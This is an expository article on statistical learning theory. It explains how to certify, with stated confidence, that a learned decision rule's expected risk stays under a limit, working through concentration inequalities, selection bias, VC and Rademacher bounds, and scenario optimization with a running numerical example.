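# High-confidence guarantees that a learned decision rule meets an expected-risk constraint

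## What has to be certified, and what the slack term is

A decision rule is a function that takes a case and returns a decision. Examples include a classifier that labels a scan as healthy or diseased, a credit-score threshold below which a bank refuses a loan, and a policy that picks a treatment for each patient. Learning algorithms build such rules from samples of past cases, and people who plan to use them often need a guarantee that the error rate on new cases will not exceed an agreed limit. No finite sample can make that certain, but statistical learning theory provides a weaker guarantee, which has a small, stated chance of being false. Statisticians were already using this idea in the 1940s, when they worked out tolerance regions, which contain a stated fraction of a population with a stated probability. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and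 colleagues, 2021) extended them to the outputs of modern prediction models.

A loss function scores each decision, here from 0 (no harm) to 1 (the worst harm). The risk of a rule f, written R(f), is its expected loss on a new case. We can't compute the risk because it depends on the unknown distribution that generates the cases, but we can compute the empirical risk, R̂(f), which is the rule's average loss on the n cases in the sample. A risk constraint requires that R(f) ≤ α, where α is a limit the user sets in advance. A certificate is a statement, computed from data, that the chosen rule meets the risk constraint with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the failure probability.

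That probability refers to the draw of the sample. The risk of a chosen rule is a fixed number, either above the limit or not. The parameter δ limits how often the whole procedure, run on fresh samples, would return a rule whose risk is above the limit. The results below also assume that sampled and future cases come independently from one distribution. If the population changes after the rule goes into use, the certificate no longer applies.

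In the running example, the loss is 0 for a correct decision and 1 for an error, the limit α is 5%, the failure probability δ is 5%, and the sample has 10,000 cases. The rule errs on 400 of them, so its empirical risk is 4%. This is below the limit, but it is only an estimate of the true risk. The slack term is the amount that the user must add to the empirical risk to get an upper bound on the true risk. Here, the rule can be certified only if the slack is at most one percentage point.

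### One rule, fixed before the data

Suppose first that the rule existed before anyone drew the sample. Two classical inequalities then give a slack. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, write both in the form that a certificate needs. With probability at least 1 − δ, Hoeffding's inequality gives

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ),

and Bennett's inequality gives

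R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √( 2V ln(1/δ) / n ) + ln(1/δ) / (3n),

where V is the variance of the loss on a single case. Bernstein's inequality leads to nearly the same expression, and authors use the two names loosely for bounds of this shape. The part with V in it is the variance term. The last part is the range term, which scales with the largest possible loss, here 1.

Both proofs begin with Chernoff's method, which multiplies the gap between risk and empirical risk by a positive number t, takes the exponential, and applies Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative quantity exceeds x with probability at most its mean divided by x. Since the cases are independent, the mean of the exponential splits into a product of n equal factors, where n is the sample size. The remaining step is to bound one factor, the mean of e^(tZ), where Z is the deviation of one case's loss from its expected value.

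The two arguments bound this factor differently. Hoeffding's uses only the fact that the loss is bounded. If Z lies in an interval of width w, the factor is at most e^(t²w²/8), as the lecture notes *Concentration of Measure* prove. Bennett's argument, given in full in MIT OpenCourseWare's *One dimensional concentration inequalities. Bennett's inequality*, expands the exponential as a power series. The second-order term contains the variance, and each higher term is at most the variance multiplied by powers of the largest possible deviation. The range therefore matters only in the higher terms, whose contribution to the slack shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n. Choosing the best t and solving for the gap finishes both proofs.

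Hoeffding's inequality in effect uses the largest possible variance for every rule. A quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, and setting V = 1/4 makes the variance term in Bennett's inequality equal to Hoeffding's slack. A rule that errs on 4% of cases has a variance of about 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384, six and a half times smaller than 1/4.

In the running case, ln(1/δ) = ln 20 ≈ 3.00. Hoeffding's slack is √(3.00/20,000) = 0.0122, which puts the upper bound on the risk at 0.0522, above the limit, so the rule fails. With V = 0.0384, Bennett's variance term is 0.0048 and its range term is 0.0001, for a slack of 0.0049. The upper bound is then 0.0449, and the same rule passes on the same sample. Certifying a measured loss of 4% would take about 15,000 cases with Hoeffding's inequality and about 2,500 with Bennett's. Greater confidence requires much less additional data than greater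 precision, because δ enters only through a logarithm. Cutting the failure probability from 5% to 0.1% makes Hoeffding's slack about one and a half times as large, while halving the slack takes four times as many cases.

As Maurer and Pontil point out, V is the true variance, which nobody observes. The figure 0.0384 came from the sample. This is easy to resolve when the loss is 0 or 1, because the variance is then R(1 − R), which depends only on the risk. A rule whose risk is exactly 5% has a variance of 0.0475 and a slack of 0.0054, so by Bennett's inequality its measured loss would fall below 4.46% on at most one sample in twenty. A rule with a higher risk would do so even less often. A measured loss of 4% is well below 4.46%, so the certificate stands. For losses that take other values, the user also has to estimate the variance from the sample, which makes the slack somewhat larger.

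For 0/1 losses, neither inequality is needed. The number of errors follows a binomial distribution, and Bates and colleagues recommend computing the bound directly from that distribution. For 400 errors in 10,000 cases, this gives an upper bound of about 0.0434. The general inequalities are still needed for other losses, and they are the ones that extend to large collections of rules.

### Why choosing the rule breaks the bound

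All of this fails if the sample helped to choose the rule. Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi explain why in *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory*. For each fixed rule, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that only a small share of the possible samples give an empirical risk far from the true risk. But those misleading samples differ from rule to rule, so on the sample in hand, some rule may well have an empirical risk far below its true risk. In the extreme case, a learner free to pick any function can pick one that memorizes the right answers for the 10,000 sampled cases and is wrong everywhere else. Its empirical risk is 0, but its true risk is 1 when the cases come from a continuous distribution.

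Less extreme choices cause problems too. Suppose a learner has K rules, each with a true risk just over 5%, so that none should pass, and their errors are independent across rules. The learner keeps the rule with the lowest measured loss and applies the Bennett test described above, which a rule passes if it makes at most 445 errors in 10,000. Binomial arithmetic gives the following results.

| Number of rules, K | Typical measured loss of the best | Chance that the best one passes |
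|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 4.7% | 5% |
| 100 | 4.5% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 4.3% | 99.6% |

A single rule is falsely certified far less often than the permitted 5% of the time, because Bennett's inequality is conservative. With a thousand rules, at least one false certificate is close to certain. Even a measured risk of 4%, as in the running case, offers no protection if the search was wide enough. Twenty yes-or-no design choices yield about a million rules. If all of them had a true risk just over 5% and erred independently, the chance that at least one would have a measured risk of 4% or lower is about 70%. Real candidates usually share many of their mistakes, which lowers these probabilities by an amount that is hard to know.

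Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on experiments that compare several treatments, explains it using Jensen's inequality. The maximum is a convex function, so the expected value of the highest estimate is at least as high as the true value of the best option. With losses, the lowest measurement is too low on average. The paper also distinguishes how far the winning estimate is from the true value of the best option and how far it is from the winner's own true value. A certificate concerns the second error, which is at least as large on average because the winner may not be the best option.

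The size of the bias depends on how much the candidates truly differ. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies systems built on language models that generate modifications of themselves and keep the one that scores best. In its model, when the candidates are scored on a fresh set of cases, the winner's measured gain exceeds its true gain by (1 − h²) × σ × κ, where σ is the spread of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ grows with the number of candidates. The rules in the table above are equally bad, so h² is zero and the winner's entire lead is noise. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) finds that the bias builds up while candidates are competing closely and becomes negligible once one of them has pulled ahead. This is reassuring for large samples with a clear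 winner, but a certificate has to hold whatever the true risks are, including when they are nearly tied.

A developer usually wants the most useful rule that satisfies the risk constraint, and useful rules tend to have risk close to the limit. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the natural procedure of estimating every candidate's risk and then deploying the most aggressively optimized one whose estimated risk is within the limit. This procedure favours candidates whose estimates understate their risk.

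### Bounding the largest gap

The standard repair is to stop asking which rule the learner will pick. Let F be the function class, the set of rules from which the learner chooses, and let

G = the supremum over f in F of R(f) − R̂(f),

the largest gap between risk and empirical risk anywhere in the class. The collection of all these gaps is an empirical process, so G is the supremum of an empirical process. Whatever rule the learner ends up with, by whatever method, its gap is at most G. Suppose someone can find a number s such that G ≤ s with probability at least 1 − δ. Then, with that same probability, R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + s holds for every rule in the class at once.

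The learner therefore accepts only rules whose empirical risk plus slack is at most α, that is, R̂(f) ≤ α − s. With probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted rule meets the risk limit. The learner may then choose among the accepted rules on any grounds, including their performance on the same sample, because the guarantee covers all of them together. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses the same margin for policies that collect their own data. It sets s to the value that G exceeds with probability δ and proves that the screened set then contains no unsafe policy except with probability δ. The true value of s is unknown in practice, so the paper approximates it by simulation, and with this approximation the guarantee holds only in the limit of many rounds.

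The size of s then determines how low a rule's measured risk must be for certification. The crudest way to set s for a finite list of N rules is to let each rule's bound fail with probability at most δ/N, so that the chances of failure add up to at most δ. This replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(N/δ) in Hoeffding's inequality. For a thousand rules, the slack in the running example rises from 0.0122 to 0.0223, so a rule would have to measure below about 2.8% to be certified against a 5% limit. The method is valid, but the slack is large because it allows for errors on rules that no sensible learner would pick. For infinite classes, the method gives no guarantee.

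Some data-dependent choices of rule need no extra slack. Bates and colleagues consider families of rules indexed by a single parameter λ, where raising λ never increases the risk. They compute an upper bound on the risk at each λ and choose the smallest λ for which the bound is below α there and at every larger value. Let λ* be the value at which the risk equals α exactly. The chosen rule violates the constraint only if the chosen λ is below λ*, which requires the bound at λ* to be below α, the true risk there. Because λ* depends on the population and not on the sample, it specifies one fixed rule, so the inequality for a single fixed rule limits the probability of this error. Without monotonicity the argument fails and, as they note, a bound that holds uniformly over the family is needed instead.

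### Three guarantees that sound alike

The certificate defined above guarantees that the risk is at most α with probability 1 − δ over samples. Much of the literature proves a different guarantee but describes it in similar words.

One alternative is a guarantee on average. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) considers losses that are monotone in a parameter, and sets that parameter so that the expected loss on the next case is at most α. This expectation is over both the calibration sample and the new case, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. The method needs little slack: with losses between 0 and 1, it requires only that n/(n+1) times the empirical risk, plus 1/(n+1), be at most α. In the running case, it allows up to 499 errors in 10,000, compared with 445 for the Bennett test and 377 for Hoeffding's inequality.

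The slack is small because the guarantee is weaker. In an experiment on finding polyps in images of the gut, with a limit of 10% on the share of polyp pixels missed, Angelopoulos and colleagues repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits of the data. The measured risk averaged 9.87%, below the limit as the theorem requires, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. If the spread is roughly normal, the measured risk exceeded the limit on about 45% of the splits. Part of that spread is noise from the 781 images used to check each result, so the true risks vary less. Still, a method that keeps the average just under the limit will exceed it on many individual samples.

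Neither guarantee implies the other. A procedure that yields a rule with 10% risk on half of all calibration samples and 0% on the rest meets a 5% limit on average but breaks it half the time. A procedure could also yield a rule with 5% risk on 95% of samples and one that is always wrong on the remaining 5%. It would then meet the limit with 95% probability, although its average risk is near 10%. The average guarantee suits someone who calibrates hundreds of systems and is responsible for the total harm. The high-probability guarantee is more useful to a hospital that will calibrate one system once. This concern with a particular calibration set leads Guo and colleagues to strengthen the average guarantee of Prinster and colleagues.

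The other similar guarantee is a bound on excess risk, also called regret, under which the learned rule's risk is, with high probability, close to that of the best rule in the class. *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (van der Laan, 2026) collects bounds of this type, which are the aim of much of learning theory. They show how efficiently a method learns, but not whether the learned rule's risk is acceptable. If the best rule in the class errs on 9% of cases, a learned rule within half a percentage point of it has done well but still breaks a 5% limit. Many of these bounds also hold only up to an unspecified constant, so they can be used to compare methods as n grows but not to decide whether 400 errors in 10,000 are few enough.

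### When no rule passes

Sometimes the tightened constraint rules out every candidate. Either no rule in the class meets the limit, or some do but the sample is too small to certify them, and the data are often insufficient to determine which is true. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022), which tests a list of candidates against the limit, abstains in this case by returning no rule. The guarantee still holds because no rule is put into use.

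If something must run even if no candidate passes, the user needs a fallback. The one-parameter families of Bates and colleagues always include a setting with zero risk, but it is useless in practice, like a diagnostic tool that lists every possible disease. Guo and colleagues assume a known policy whose risk is at most α and revert to it when no candidate passes. Prinster and colleagues also start from a safe policy, but instead of switching between it and the new one, they limit how much more likely the new policy can make any action than the safe policy does. Lowering that limit moves the behaviour back toward the safe policy. Both of these policy-based methods need separate evidence that the fallback is safe, usually a record of past use, and the final guarantee is no better than that evidence.

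A refusal also tempts people to try again. Somebody who draws a new sample after each failure and stops at the first success is selecting among samples, much as the learner above selected among rules, and has to divide δ among the attempts. Even without retries, the certificate limits only the chance that a bad rule passes. The share of bad rules among those that pass also depends on which rules were tested. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* gives an example with no safety margin in the test. A candidate that makes things worse by e is measured with normally distributed noise of standard deviation e, and is accepted if it appears to help. The measurement is unbiased over all trials, but over the trials in which the candidate is accepted, it overstates the candidate's value by about 1.53e on average. A margin makes such acceptances rarer, but a team whose candidates all break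 the limit will still get a few certificates, all of them false.

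## Bounding the error of every rule at once (1971–2002)

The simplest way to bound the supremum of the empirical process is the union bound, the method already described for a finite list of N rules, which lets each rule's bound fail with probability δ/N. With Hoeffding's inequality, it gives a slack of about 0.022 for 1,000 rules in the running case. Because N enters only through its logarithm, the slack grows slowly, reaching 0.029 for a million rules.

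More than half of the slack for 1,000 rules comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the largest possible variance. Bennett's inequality, with a failure probability of 0.05/1,000 for each rule, gives a slack of 0.0100 at a risk of 5%. A rule from the list would then pass with at most 399 errors in 10,000, so the running case, with 400, fails by one error. Exact binomial probabilities give a tighter bound. A rule with a risk of 5% makes 400 errors or fewer on about 1.2 samples in a million, and 0.05 divided by that probability is about 40,000. The union bound can therefore certify that the best of roughly 40,000 rules has a risk of at most 5% if its measured loss is 4%, provided someone wrote down the list before seeing the sample.

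The argument needs a bound with an explicit failure probability for each rule. Van der Laan explains that an asymptotic guarantee for each of K estimators does not imply that all K guarantees hold together when K grows with the sample size. The union bound is also too conservative when rules resemble each other. Thresholds of 0.500 and 0.501 on the same score make nearly the same errors, so their estimates tend to fail on the same samples, but the bound adds their failure probabilities as if they failed on different ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues cite this dependence between neighbouring settings as a reason to look for less conservative corrections.

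For an infinite class, ln N is infinite and the bound is useless. A crude fix is to count only the rules that a computer can store. A classifier with ten 32-bit parameters is one of 2³²⁰ such rules, which gives a slack of 0.106. But this slack depends on the number format, which has little to do with how easily the class can fit a sample by chance.

### Counting patterns of decisions

In 1971, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found a better way to count rules, by the distinct patterns of decisions they make on a given set of cases. Many rules make the same decision on every case in the set, so they have the same empirical risk. The growth function, Π(n), is the largest number of patterns that the class can produce on n cases. For example, a class might contain every rule that accepts a case when its score is at least some threshold t. There are infinitely many values of t, but only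 the position of t among the sorted scores matters, so these rules produce at most n + 1 of the 2ⁿ conceivable patterns.

A class of rules shatters a set of cases if it can produce every possible pattern of accept and reject decisions on them. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set the class shatters. Score thresholds have VC dimension 1, because no threshold accepts the lower of two scores and rejects the higher. Linear classifiers with k inputs and an intercept have VC dimension k + 1, so those with nine inputs have VC dimension 10. The VC dimension often equals the number of parameters, but rules that accept x when sin(ωx) is positive have one parameter, ω, and an infinite VC dimension.

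Sauer's lemma bounds the growth function by Π(n) ≤ (en/d)^d for n ≥ d, where d is the VC dimension. The growth function can therefore double with every added case only up to n = d, and beyond that it grows no faster than a polynomial. The approach works because the logarithm of the number of patterns then grows no faster than d ln n, which is much slower than n.

### The proof with a ghost sample

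Counting patterns on the sample does not by itself bound the true risk, which depends on the whole distribution. Two rules that agree on all 10,000 sampled cases can have very different true risks. Vapnik and Chervonenkis therefore introduced a second sample of n cases from the same distribution. Authors call it a ghost sample because it exists only in the proof. MLweb's teaching page *Symmetrization (where we start seeing ghost samples)* explains that once the ghost sample stands in for the true risk, the problem involves only the rules' decisions on two finite samples.

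Suppose some rule f has a true risk more than ε above its empirical risk on the real sample. The choice of f depends only on the real sample, so f is independent of the ghost sample. If nε² is at least 2, Chebyshev's inequality implies that f's average loss on the ghost sample is within ε/2 of its true risk with probability at least one half. When that happens, f's average loss on the ghost sample exceeds its average loss on the real one by more than ε/2. The probability that some rule's true risk exceeds its empirical risk by more than ε is therefore at most twice the probability that some rule's average losses on the two samples differ by more than ε/2.

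The proof then pairs each real case with the ghost case in the same position and swaps the two if a fair coin, tossed separately for each pair, lands heads. Both cases in a pair come from the same distribution, so swapping them changes no probability. Once the 2n cases are fixed, the coin tosses are the only source of chance. For a single pattern of decisions, the difference between the two average losses is a mean of n independent terms, each between −1 and 1 with expected value 0. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that this mean exceeds ε/2 is at most e^(−nε²/8).

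There are at most Π(2n) patterns on the 2n cases, so the union bound finishes the proof:

P(G > ε) ≤ 2 Π(2n) e^(−nε²/8),

where G is the largest gap between risk and empirical risk. Setting the right side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the slack

s = √( 8 (ln Π(2n) + ln(2/δ)) / n ).

For VC dimension 10 in the running case, Sauer's lemma gives ln Π(20,000) ≤ 10 × ln(2e × 10,000/10) = 86.0. The other logarithm, ln 40, is 3.7, so the slack is √(8 × 89.7/10,000) = 0.27 and the upper bound on the risk is 31%. This is too loose to show that the rule meets the 5% limit. Even a rule with no errors in 10,000 cases would fail, and reducing the slack to one percentage point would take about 13 million cases.

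Some of this comes from loose constants. Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi, in *Model Selection and Error Estimation*, state the inequality as P(G > ε) ≤ 4 E[S] e^(−nε²), where S is the number of patterns on the 2n cases actually drawn. Bounding S with Sauer's lemma reduces the slack to √((86.0 + 4.4)/10,000) = 0.095, which is a third of the earlier figure but still nearly ten times what the running case allows.

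Chaining can also remove the factor ln n. It replaces each rule with a sequence of increasingly fine approximations and applies a union bound at each level, but this makes the constants larger. *Improved Vapnik Cervonenkis bounds* therefore uses only one step of chaining, which leaves a term in ln ln n but keeps the constants small enough for numerical use. As Zou (2026) recounts in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, uniform convergence arguments show that a learner can come within ε of the best rule in an ordinary class with a number of cases proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², and no method can improve on that rate for every distribution. The constant of proportionality is unspecified. If it were 1, the error for VC dimension 10 in the running case would be √(13/10,000) = 0.036. Better proofs could thus tighten the bound considerably, but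 a bound that covers every distribution and depends only on the VC dimension seems unlikely to reach one percentage point here.

Zou's own result concerns partial classes, whose rules may be undefined on some cases, such as those too close to a decision boundary. The same number of cases suffices to learn a partial class, but uniform convergence, which would bound every rule's error at once, is no longer guaranteed, and picking the rule with the lowest empirical risk can fail.

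### Making the slack depend on the risk

The bounds above give every rule in the class the same slack. A rule that errs on 1% of cases has a much smaller variance than one that errs on half of them, so its empirical risk should be more accurate. Relative-deviation bounds exploit this by dividing each rule's gap by the square root of its risk before taking the supremum. Vapnik gave the first such bound, and Martin Anthony and John Shawe-Taylor improved its constant in 1993. In the version that Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri (2013), in *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions*, prove, with probability at least 1 − δ every rule in the class satisfies

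R(f) − R̂(f) ≤ 2 √( u R(f) ), where u = (ln Π(2n) + ln(4/δ)) / n.

The risk appears on both sides, so we solve the quadratic inequality to get √R(f) ≤ √u + √(u + R̂(f)), which has only measurable quantities on the right. When the empirical risk is 0, the bound on R(f) is 4u, which shrinks like (ln n)/n, while the ordinary bound shrinks only like √((ln n)/n).

The proof again uses a ghost sample and random swaps. After the swaps, the spread of a pattern's difference depends on the number of pairs in which exactly one of the two losses is 1, which is at most the total number of errors on both samples. Dividing the difference by the square root of that total cancels the dependence, so Hoeffding's inequality gives the same small probability however many errors a pattern has. Introducing the ghost sample is harder than before, because it relies on a binomial count reaching its expected value with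 probability greater than one quarter whenever the chance of success on each trial exceeds 1/n. Cortes and colleagues report that several earlier publications used this fact without proving it, and that they know of no proof in the machine learning literature before Greenberg and Mohri's in 2013.

In the running case with VC dimension 10, u is 0.0090. The table compares the upper bounds on the risk for different measured losses.

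| Measured loss | Basic ghost-sample bound | Version with smaller constants | Relative-deviation bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 30.8% | 13.5% | 10.0% |
| 1% | 27.8% | 10.5% | 5.4% |
| 0.5% | 27.3% | 10.0% | 4.6% |
| 0% | 26.8% | 9.5% | 3.6% |

Of the three bounds, only the relative-deviation bound can certify any rule here. A rule passes if it makes at most 74 errors in 10,000 cases. Certifying a measured loss of 4% would require about 245,000 cases, compared with 1.4 million for the version with smaller constants. But for one fixed rule, Bennett's inequality requires only about 3,000 cases, even with the variance set at its value for a risk of 5%.

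### Measuring the class on the sample itself

The growth function counts the patterns a class can produce on the worst possible set of cases. The class may produce far fewer on the cases that actually occur, so a bound computed from the sample could be much smaller. McDiarmid's inequality makes such bounds possible. If changing the i-th of n independent cases can change a function's value by at most cᵢ, then the probability that the function exceeds its expected value by t or more is at most e^(−2t²/Σcᵢ²).

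The supremum G satisfies this condition. Replacing one case changes each rule's empirical risk by at most 1/n, so it changes the largest gap by at most 1/n as well. McDiarmid's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

G ≤ E[G] + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The last term is 0.0122 in the running case, exactly Hoeffding's slack for one fixed rule. The random fluctuation of the worst gap is thus no larger a problem than the fluctuation of a single average, however rich the class is. All the extra cost of choosing among many rules is in E[G], the expected size of the worst gap. (Talagrand's inequality, a sharper result of the same kind, takes account of the variance as well.)

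E[G] still depends on the unknown distribution, but the swapping argument bounds it by a quantity that the sample can estimate. Attach to each case a random sign σᵢ, equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and define

M = the average, over the random signs, of the supremum over f in F of (2/n) Σ σᵢ ℓᵢ(f),

where ℓᵢ(f) is the loss of rule f on case i. Then E[G] ≤ E[M]. Half of M is the empirical Rademacher complexity of the class of losses. It measures how well the rules' losses can line up with pure noise. A class with one rule has M = 0, because the signs average out. If the class can produce every pattern of 0/1 losses on the sample, some rule has a loss of 1 exactly where the sign is positive, and M = 1.

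Vladimir Koltchinskii, Bartlett and colleagues, and Shahar Mendelson proposed this quantity as a complexity measure around 2000, and papers by Koltchinskii and Dmitry Panchenko and by Bartlett and Mendelson in 2002 helped make it standard. Bartlett and colleagues show that, for classifiers, evaluating it for each draw of the signs amounts to flipping a random subset of the labels and finding the rule with the lowest empirical risk on the altered sample. This is useful in practice because the training algorithm can be used to measure the complexity of its own class. If the algorithm fails to find the best rule, however, the estimate of M is too low and the certificate may be false.

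M varies from sample to sample too. Replacing one case changes it by at most 2/n, so a second use of McDiarmid's inequality shows that M is unlikely to be far below its expected value. Combining the two steps gives a certificate for every rule in the class. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + M + 3 √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

The final term is 0.041 in the running case. A rule with a measured loss of 4% therefore fails even if M is 0, and a rule can pass only if its measured loss is below 0.93%. Bartlett and colleagues also propose measuring the class by counting the patterns on the sample, which gives a corresponding term of 0.12. A third proposal splits the sample in half and finds the rule whose losses on the halves differ most. This takes one run of the training algorithm with half the labels flipped, and the term is 0.064.

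Score thresholds show what the method can achieve under good conditions. If no two scores are equal, the sum of random signs up to a threshold is a random walk, and the expected maximum of a walk of n steps is about √(2n/π), or 80 for 10,000 cases. This gives M ≈ 0.016 for every such sample. Because M does not vary, the user needs only the first McDiarmid term, and the total slack is 0.028, compared with 0.038 from the VC inequality with the smaller constants for the same class. A rule would still have to measure below 2.2% to pass.

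*Relative Deviation Margin Bounds* (2020) combines relative deviations with a form of Rademacher complexity. It bounds the gap by a multiple of the square root of the risk, using an empirical loss that also counts correct but narrow decisions as errors. The leading constant is 16√2, about 22.6. In the running case, a rule with a risk of 5% would have a slack of 0.14 even if the complexity term were 0. Because this slack is larger than the risk, the bound cannot certify anything at this sample size, but it is useful for showing how the error shrinks as n grows.

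### Classes that depend on the sample

Every bound so far applies to a class of rules fixed before the sample is drawn. In practice, the class often depends on the sample. *Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization* (Foster, Kale and colleagues, 2019) gives examples such as using the training sample to choose a feature transformation, a normalization or a degree of regularization, and then fitting a predictor to the same sample. In deep learning, the network learns both its representation of the data and its final predictor from one sample.

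Applying the usual bound to the resulting class can give a false certificate. For example, if the rule that memorizes the sample is treated as a class with one member, Hoeffding's inequality would bound its risk at 1.2%, when the true risk may be 100%. The ghost-sample proof fails because swapping a real case for a ghost case changes the class over which the supremum is taken. The argument from McDiarmid's inequality fails because replacing one case may replace the whole class, which can change G by much more than 1/n.

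Structural risk minimization avoids the problem by fixing a sequence of classes in advance, usually nested from simple to complex, and dividing the failure probability among them. If class k receives δ/(2k²), the shares add up to less than δ. The bounds for all the classes then hold together, and the learner may use the sample to choose a class. Bartlett and colleagues add a term to each class's penalty to account for this choice. If the k-th class has VC dimension k and the learner chooses the tenth, the slack under the version with smaller constants rises only from 0.095 to 0.098. But the sequence must not depend on the sample. The method therefore covers choosing between the first ten and the first twenty inputs in a fixed order, while choosing the ten best inputs from thousands requires a separate class in the sequence for every possible subset.

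The luckiness framework, which Shawe-Taylor and others introduced in 1998, allows some sequences that do depend on the sample. Its best-known example ranks linear classifiers by their margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest correctly classified cases. Bartlett and colleagues quote a margin bound whose slack does not depend on the number of inputs. But in the running case that slack is about 3.6 even with the widest possible margin, so the bound on the risk exceeds 1 and is vacuous. Foster and colleagues write that the framework's technical conditions make it hard to find useful measures of luckiness beyond the margin and the VC dimension on the sample.

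Sample compression takes a different approach. Some algorithms return a rule that depends on only k of the n cases, in the sense that the algorithm would return the same rule if it received those k cases alone. A support vector machine, for instance, is determined by its support vectors, the cases on or inside the margin. Once somebody names the k cases, the rule is fixed and the other n − k cases serve as a fresh sample for it. There are C(n, k) ways to name k cases out of n, so the union bound gives

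R(f) ≤ R̂′(f) + √( (ln C(n, k) + ln(1/δ)) / (2(n − k)) ),

where R̂′ is the average loss on the remaining cases.

For k = 10 in the running case, ln C(10,000, 10) is 77.0 and the slack is 0.063. With Bennett's inequality instead of Hoeffding's, a rule passes if its measured loss on the remaining cases is just under 2%, and a rule with no errors on those cases has a risk of at most 0.8%. These figures are better than those for VC dimension 10, and they hold even if the VC dimension is infinite. The advantage disappears when the rule depends on many cases. With 1,000 support vectors, the slack under Hoeffding's inequality is 0.42. If k is unknown in advance, the user has to divide δ among its possible values.

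When no small set of cases determines the rule, one can try to cover every class that could have arisen. The union of the classes over all possible samples is fixed, so the ordinary bounds apply to it, but Foster and colleagues warn that it can be too rich to give an informative bound. The ghost-sample proof allows a smaller union, because its swaps only move cases within the pool of 2n real and ghost cases. It is enough to cover the classes that arise from n-case subsets of that pool. Yoram Gat used this idea in 2001, and Adam Cannon and colleagues extended it in 2002, both by counting patterns. Foster and colleagues replace the count with a form of Rademacher complexity, which extends the result to any bounded loss. With real and ghost samples of 10,000 cases each, the terms in their bound that do not depend on the class already add up to 0.14.

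That approach ignores the fact that similar samples usually lead to similar classes. Foster and colleagues use this fact through a property they call hypothesis set stability. A family of classes is β-stable if, whenever two samples differ in one case, each rule in one class has a counterpart in the other whose loss differs by at most β on every possible case. Replacing one case then changes G by at most 1/n + 2β, and McDiarmid's inequality works again. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class built from the sample satisfies

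R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + 2C + (1 + 2βn) √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ),

where C is a Rademacher complexity that allows the class to change with the sample. A fixed class has β = 0, which gives the usual bound. If β = 1/n, the last term is three times as large as before, or 0.037. If β = 1/√n, it is about 2.5 and the bound is vacuous.

The learner's final choice within the class need not be stable, which is the main advantage over older bounds, which require the whole algorithm to be stable. In distillation, for example, a developer first trains a complex predictor and then picks a simpler one whose outputs stay within a fixed distance of it. If replacing one training case barely changes the complex predictor, it also barely changes the set of permitted simple predictors, so the bound holds however the developer chooses among them. The class may still be too large for a useful certificate. For bagging, which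 averages predictors each trained on p of the n sample cases, Foster and colleagues derive a complexity term of 2√(2p ln(4n)/n) when the loss changes no faster than the prediction. With subsets of 100 cases from a sample of 10,000, this term is 0.92.

The definition also causes a problem in the running example, where every loss is 0 or 1. Two such losses that differ at all differ by 1, so a family with β below 1 must contain rules with the same losses whichever sample produced it, which makes it effectively a fixed class. To benefit from stability, the user has to replace the 0/1 loss with a continuous one that is never smaller, such as a loss that rises gradually as a case approaches the decision boundary. The certificate then applies to the error rate as well, but the measured value of the new loss is higher than 4% if any correct decisions fall near the boundary.

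### Decisions from sampled constraints

Engineers developed a closely related theory for making decisions under uncertain constraints. A power company, for example, may want the cheapest generating capacity that meets demand on at least 95% of days. The scenario approach samples N past days and finds the cheapest capacity that would have met demand on all of them. *Complexity Is an Effective Observable to Tune Early Stopping in Scenario Optimization* defines the risk of a decision as the probability that it violates a newly drawn constraint. This is the expected 0/1 loss, and the chosen decision has an empirical risk of 0 because it satisfies every sampled constraint.

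The best results concern convex problems, in which the cost and every constraint are convex in the decision variables. With d variables and N sampled constraints, the solution depends on at most d of those constraints, so it is a compressed rule. In 2008, Marco Campi and Simone Garatti showed that, for feasible problems with a unique solution, the probability of a risk above ε is at most the probability that a binomial variable with N trials and success probability ε is below d. With ten variables and 10,000 samples, the risk is at most 0.16% with 95% confidence, compared with 0.8% from the general compression argument. About 310 samples are enough to limit the risk to 5% at the same confidence.

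These numbers are far better than anything above, but they hold only if the problem is convex and the decision violates none of the sampled constraints. A decision that violated 400 of 10,000 constraints would need a different analysis. *A Survey on Scenario Theory, Complexity, and Compression-Based Learning and Generalization* (Rocchetta, Mey and Oliehoek, 2024) examines how scenario guarantees relate to compression and complexity bounds for support vector machines, both when the classes are separable and when some errors are unavoidable. *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (2026) extends the approach to several criteria. It bounds the probability that the risks for all the criteria lie in a region that depends on how many samples of each kind determined the decision. Neyman–Pearson classification also treats different kinds of error separately, capping one error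 rate while minimizing another.

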